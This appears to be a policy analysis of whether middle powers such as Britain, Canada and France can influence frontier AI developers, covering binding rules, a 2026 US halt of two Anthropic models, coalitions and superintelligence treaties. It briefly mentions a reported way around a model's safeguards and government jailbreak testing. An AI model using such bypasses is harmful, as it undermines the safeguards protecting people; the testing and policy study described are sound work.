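According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, Anthropic told the MPs that "the rules should be binding", and both Anthropic and OpenAI said voluntary pledges were not enough. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the two companies and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day in early December.

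A developer can sincerely want such rules, because a law also delays its competitors, while a pause by one company delays only that company. But large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and supporting regulation in general earns a company goodwill without committing it to any particular duty. A company's position on a specific bill is therefore better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's stricter AI safety bill, while Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support.

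The committee asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to check, and pointed to five principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive had just published, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law giving a public body confidential access could let someone outside the company check the findings while protecting its secrets.

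### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of their twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026 to find out how common binding rules are. They read the original texts and kept only the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or addressed risks specific to it. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

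Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those 85.

| | Binding provisions | Binding duty on developers to test models | Binding duty on developers to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 12 | No | No |
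| Canada | At least 1 | No | No |
| France, without EU law | 0 | No | No |

Counting a country's rules can mislead. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, one of the largest collections outside the EU, but the twelve binding ones are all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none of the twelve places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. France's binding rules all come from the EU. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

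The study's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The detailed findings include one exception, South Korea, whose AI law took effect in 2026. Korea applies this requirement only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet two other conditions, so a model could face the strictest European duties and none of the corresponding Korean ones.

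The comparison favours the EU somewhat, because Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act. They also left out defence and national security, and they recorded what the texts require, not whether anyone complies. A Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, so a country with no binding AI law may still influence companies a good deal. Britain's access to models before release is another example of such influence. Schwab and colleagues still make a convincing case for their main finding, that middle powers have written a lot about advanced AI but placed hardly any legal duties on the companies that build it.

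### Do European rules change conduct elsewhere?

Lawyers call it the *Brussels effect* when companies follow EU rules worldwide because making separate products would cost too much. Apple's responses to two EU laws show when this happens. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C charging everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because making two kinds of phone would be expensive. But it allowed rival app stores only in the EU, because it could use software to limit the change to that region.

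European AI rules could change how companies build models worldwide or only how they operate in Europe. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European regulators the full documents, which costs little. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a company is unlikely to train a second, less safe version for Americans. Each argument seems right about some duties. A company can easily limit reports and summaries to Europe, but better security against theft protects the model everywhere. Safeguards fall in between, because a company can switch a filter on or off by country.

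An early case under another EU law shows that access to a market can change a frontier developer's conduct. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned four weeks later with age checks, clearer privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Days before the return, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it may have planned that anyway.

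The AI Act has very likely (about 85 per cent) changed at least one frontier developer's safety documents or internal procedures in ways that apply outside Europe, because companies tend to use one safety framework for all markets. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the companies had made similar promises in Seoul, and California now requires published frameworks. The chance that the Act has made a developer cancel or substantially delay a model worldwide is probably below 10 per cent.

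There seems to be no public case of a developer refusing to release a frontier model in the EU because of Article 55, although critics of the Act say that developers respond to it by keeping products out of Europe. Developers have delayed or withheld some products, but they did so before the Act's duties for models applied, and the main obstacle was usually privacy law. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU about four months after the United States and the United Kingdom, and Anthropic's Claude about ten months after. Canada, which had no AI law, waited even longer for both. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold new models that handle images from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable.

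If a developer did withdraw, Europeans would lose the model's benefits but still face some of its dangers, since a criminal elsewhere could use it to attack a European hospital. The hospital's defenders might lack the best tool for finding its weaknesses. Governments already worry about losing access for other reasons. MLex reports that a British parliamentary committee took the recent American restrictions on advanced models as proof that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies. The more a country's companies and public services depend on a model, the harder it is for regulators to threaten a ban.

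## Whether middle powers gain leverage by acting together

Several research organisations have proposed that middle powers deal with frontier developers as a group, because each has little to offer or withhold on its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the fairly modest case that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some control over the technology they depend on. Getting a developer to change how it builds or releases a model is harder. A coalition would also have to account for the US government, which halted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without its allies intervening.

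### How Washington halted Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected users. Three days later, it received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model. The directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

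Americans lost access too. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The directive did not specify the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Britain's AISI, the US government and private testers had all attacked the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Britain had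 helped to test a model that the US government then withdrew from British users.

Americans regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Bove mentions no similar promise to an allied government.

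American officials had already tested Fable 5 before its launch, so the promise partly confirmed an existing practice. The halt is much clearer evidence of influence than anything the three middle powers can show. Anthropic withdrew a model from sale the same day it received an order from the US government. The government could issue that order because it has legal authority over the company, and a coalition of other countries would not gain that authority by being larger.

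### What restricted access to Mythos meant for allies

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that maintain critical software. Csernatoni and Pawlak name Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among its members. Resilience Media describes the arrangement as a head start for a handful of companies.

Allied countries benefited indirectly. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the fix too. But the hospital may also run software that a small French supplier wrote, which nobody at Project Glasswing had a particular reason to check. A government without the model could not search such programs for flaws itself, or judge from its own tests how urgently to replace them.

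AISI's early access put the British government in a better position than Canada or France, which had to rely mostly on what AISI and Anthropic published. Even the British position was insecure, as the White House's hold on new models showed in September.

In early June, shortly before the halt, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued that earlier cyber crises had shown middle powers to be stronger together than apart. This is convincing for defence, because a country that finds a flaw in widely used software can warn ten others with almost no effort, if its agreement with the developer allows it. Such cooperation protects the members from a model's effects but gives them no say over the model.

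### What a coalition could pool

In a guest commentary for RUSI, McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern propose a British-Canadian partnership that would combine the work of AISI and its Canadian counterparts. They intend it mainly to help both countries adopt AI faster, including in their armed forces, and they regard safety as a condition of public trust. The partnership would include a bilateral visa and exchange programme, and Canada would copy the British practice of paying technical staff more than other civil servants. Allies in Europe and Asia could join later.

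A joint team could find more flaws in the short time before a release, and developers have fixed such flaws when AISI reported them, so a larger team has more to offer a developer. Its main weakness is that if the developer or the White House keeps it out, several countries lose access at once.

The same commentary calls for shared procurement. Governments could agree to buy only models that a member's institute had tested before release. If their joint contracts were worth $500 million a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, too little to make the company redesign a model. It might be enough to secure two weeks of testing, which would cost the company far less than a redesign.

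A ministry cannot credibly threaten to buy elsewhere if it cannot switch suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) therefore recommends that governments arrange alternative suppliers in advance and require suppliers' systems to work with one another. These precautions cost money, and a government may never need them.

*Markets.* The developer in the earlier example earns $2 per resident and faces a rule that costs $200 million a year to follow. It would leave the United Kingdom, where it earns $140 million, and Canada, where it earns $83 million. If both countries adopted exactly the same rule, so that the developer had to pay the cost only once, it would stay, because its combined earnings would be $223 million.

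Suppose Washington offers Canada lower tariffs in return for exempting American developers, and Canada accepts. The developer can then leave Britain and keep its Canadian profit without following the rule. The coalition's leverage therefore depends on its least committed member, and Canada has already given up a digital tax under American pressure. Patrick expects both superpowers to obstruct such groups, and members' differing interests and values to limit their solidarity. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, went further in July 2026, arguing that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby's government would benefit if they stayed divided, but the split between Britain and France over the 2025 Paris declaration supports his point.

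Shared computers would let members run open-weight or national models if an American company cut them off. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a coalition needs only enough capacity to make its dependence reversible and its rules credible, which is far less than full independence. This capacity would influence developers indirectly, because a regulator can threaten to ban a model more convincingly if hospitals and ministries can keep working without it. The approach fails if the substitute is much worse, or if the computers themselves depend on American chips and cloud companies.

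*The chip supply chain.* The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) points out that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced chips. In principle, a coalition could make further supplies depend on safety rules for the developers that use the chips.

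This is the strongest lever of the five and the hardest to use. None of Canada, France or the United Kingdom controls it. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. Chips already in data centres would keep working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a longer-term difficulty, predicting that better algorithms will eventually let developers build extremely capable systems on widely available hardware.

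### An agreement to restrain superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture, have designed an agreement under which middle powers would prevent anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. Members would try to deter every country, including the United States and China. The organisations reason that a middle power can't win a race to build superintelligence and, without the agreement, would have to ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best. Even a loyal ally would be in danger if that superpower lost control of its system.

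*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict dangerous research at home and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. They would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. The two superpowers would restrain their own companies, and middle powers could help with inspection and export controls, whereas the ControlAI and Conjecture plan would require middle powers to coerce a country that many of them rely on for defence.

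Both designs need a way to verify compliance that governments would accept. The American-Chinese version at least fits the interests of the countries that have to act, since no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) takes a similar view of Burnham's G20 plan, arguing that Britain can lead the effort to prevent a loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had asked whether Britain could coordinate the middle powers. Such coordination would fit the G20 plan if the middle powers agreed on a text that the superpowers might later accept, but a coalition meant to coerce Washington would make their acceptance less likely.

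### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence American and Chinese AI development, because these attempts fail and do harm. His essay is the most thorough criticism of the whole approach.

Leicht's main example of failure is the EU's AI Act. He accepts that the safety chapter of its code of practice is well made, but he expects any rule that becomes a real burden to fall, because a developer can ask the US government to threaten the Europeans. He also doubts that the Act adds enough to California's law to justify the effort. He thinks campaigns at the UN for "red lines" on AI are even less promising, since the UN cannot make a major power do anything. He says ControlAI and Conjecture are honest about how much force their aim would require,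 but he thinks no government would join their plan. It gives each member a large reward for defecting and no way to back down, and it involves threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

He thinks the prospects are getting worse. Foreign rules are most likely to succeed when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies get used to complying. AI is now too important for politicians to ignore, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies. He writes that the "heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over", and he expects a Democratic administration to be hardly more welcoming of such rules.

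On Leicht's account, the harm occurs in both the United States and middle powers. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation, and open talk of constraining the United States makes treaties harder to negotiate. In middle powers, advocates ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Ministers worried about their own country's decline then stop listening, even on subjects where the advocates' expertise would help. Some advocates have also been reluctant to support European computing and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

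Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI that others build. They would need to defend against criminals and terrorists who use it, and to develop defensive technology, which rising European military budgets could help pay for. They would also need to plan for lost jobs. The American government can tax the AI companies that replace American workers, but a middle power may lose the wages while the profits go abroad. A country that prepares badly could also endanger others, for instance by starting a war it thinks it must fight now or never, or by cutting off chip supplies in desperation.

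He sees one way a middle power might eventually regain influence over how others develop AI, which is to become strong by pursuing its own interests. Leicht similarly thinks, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, that alliances last when allies keep producing something the Americans want.

### Replies to Leicht

One reply is that preparing at home and influencing developers draw on the same knowledge. In an online discussion of the essay, Oladimeji argues that a Nigerian policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more in international negotiations. AISI is a stronger example, since its cyber team tells British ministers how fast the threat is growing, and the jailbreaks its testers find help developers repair their safeguards. If AISI stopped helping developers, it would save little money and probably lose the access it needs to warn its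 own government.

This is a good reply to Leicht on testing institutes but a weaker one on campaign groups, his main target. A campaigner who spends a year seeking signatures for a treaty can't use that year to help a health service prepare for cyberattacks, even though some knowledge carries over between the two.

Leicht also sets a high standard for success. The record of Canada, France and the United Kingdom supports him if influence means steering the development of frontier AI, but it is better than he suggests if influence also includes getting developers to repair safeguards and write safety documents they would not otherwise have written. These gains are small, but they should be judged against AISI's small budget.

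Recent British experience counts against Leicht's point about credibility. AISI's directors kept the government's attention when they warned Burnham about loss of control, a global danger. He responded with a Cabinet committee at home and a call for an international agreement. But the directors are officials with test results, and they wrote after a cyberattack on a British ministry. A campaign group making the same argument a year earlier might have had the reception Leicht describes.

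Another reply is that governments' willingness to act can change suddenly. Wilkinson et al. (2026), writing for Chatham House, point out that lasting international rules more often follow disasters than foresight. Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new rules for banks. An AI crisis could also make governments briefly willing to act. Countries that had already agreed on tests and definitions could then offer them for immediate use, even if nobody had wanted them before. The argument is reasonable, but it could be used to justify almost any amount of fruitless preparation, so the preparation needs a limit on time or cost.

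Some people inside the companies may also want outside pressure. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa whose rules kept most speakers anonymous. One advocate, just back from California, said that people building frontier models at several companies distrusted the American government and wanted middle powers to act. This account is second-hand, and those employees do not decide what their companies release. Another speaker said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition first.

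Forethought proposes a plan that draws on both sides. Middle powers would first preserve their economic and military strength, partly by insisting on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would then use that strength to demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China dominate them. The plan targets abuse of power by a government and would do less about a system its developer cannot control. As with any coalition, it also depends on allies refusing separate deals.

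### Would national computing and models help?

Canada, France and the United Kingdom are all paying for national computing and supporting national AI companies. Ministers usually justify this by pointing to dependence on American suppliers, and the June halt strengthened their case. The effect of this spending on safety depends on what it buys.

Giving public researchers computing power clearly helps them test open-weight models and do alignment research. Spare computing capacity for hospitals and ministries also makes it easier for a country to be firm with a foreign supplier. In this respect, following Leicht's advice to prepare at home would increase a country's influence abroad.

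Owning the computers is important for this purpose, because having them on national territory is not enough. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing for the whole country. Meta's data centre will not give Canada a fallback if Meta or the US government decides to withhold access. Publicly owned computing is harder for foreigners to cut off, but it probably costs more, and the money could instead help Canadian firms use AI.

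National models are a more doubtful investment for safety. A government that backs a developer has a reason to protect it from strict rules, as France did when it tried to soften the AI Act partly for Mistral's benefit. A model somewhat behind the frontier gives its home country a fallback but little influence over the leading developers.

Building a true frontier model would require cooperation on a larger scale. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that Europe and similar economies could probably assemble enough computing power from existing, planned and achievable capacity. Leicht now also favours an attempt. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. That is about $125 billion a year, nearly ninety times the combined public spending on AI that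 Canada, France and the United Kingdom have planned. Responding to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that dismissing every cheaper option as self-deception could become a case for doing nothing.

Such a coalition would control a frontier developer, so it could inspect training from the inside, require safeguards by law and show whether a careful developer can keep up. The United States and China would also find it harder to leave the coalition out of an agreement. But the coalition would add another competitor at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened their safety promises because of competitors, and another could weaken the restraint that remains.

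Leicht describes a version of this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview. If a coalition stayed four months behind American companies and released its model weights for free, every dangerous new capability would reach terrorists and hostile states four months after the Americans developed it, and defenders would have only that long to prepare. American companies would also have just four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it, so Washington would have strong reasons to stop the project. Keeping the weights private would reduce the danger from terrorists and hostile states, but not the commercial conflict.

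For safety alone, the three countries would probably gain more from testing capacity and a reliable fallback than from national champions. A joint frontier developer might eventually give them much more influence, but they would have to accept its safety rules before spending the money, because afterwards each would want the model released.

### What would show each side wrong

The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the best available test of Leicht's main claim. The claim would be wrong if the Commission ordered a costly change to how a company contains its models, the company applied it worldwide, and the Commission kept the order in place despite American threats. A European fine that the company paid without changing anything would not count against the claim. If the Commission withdrew a well-founded order after a threat of tariffs, that would be strong evidence for it.

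His claim about credibility needs a different test, such as comparing organisations that campaign for international limits with organisations in the same country that work only on preparing that country for AI. If ministers consult both equally often, the loss of credibility he describes is small. If groups gain access soon after dropping their international campaigns, he is probably right.

The case for a coalition would be weaker if Washington interrupted access again and each ally negotiated its own exemption. When Britain lost early access to new models in September, there was no public sign that other middle powers refused to buy them or made any joint demand. That was a weak test, because no coalition had promised to do either. A written agreement on joint purchasing or testing would allow a fair test, and Colby would be proved right if members abandoned it at the first American objection.

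The crisis argument has been partly tested. After the alarm of September 2026, governments issued both a call for control of frontier models and the Paris Call within two months, but they adopted no binding international rule. If a much worse incident leads to nothing binding within about a year, the case for preparing binding agreements in advance will look weak.

Outside EU law, a coalition without the United States probably has a less than 10 per cent chance of getting a frontier developer to delay a release or change its training by the end of 2027. Joint testing by two or more middle powers has perhaps a 40 per cent chance of leading to a repaired safeguard by then, since AISI already has the method and mainly needs to include a partner's staff in the testing.
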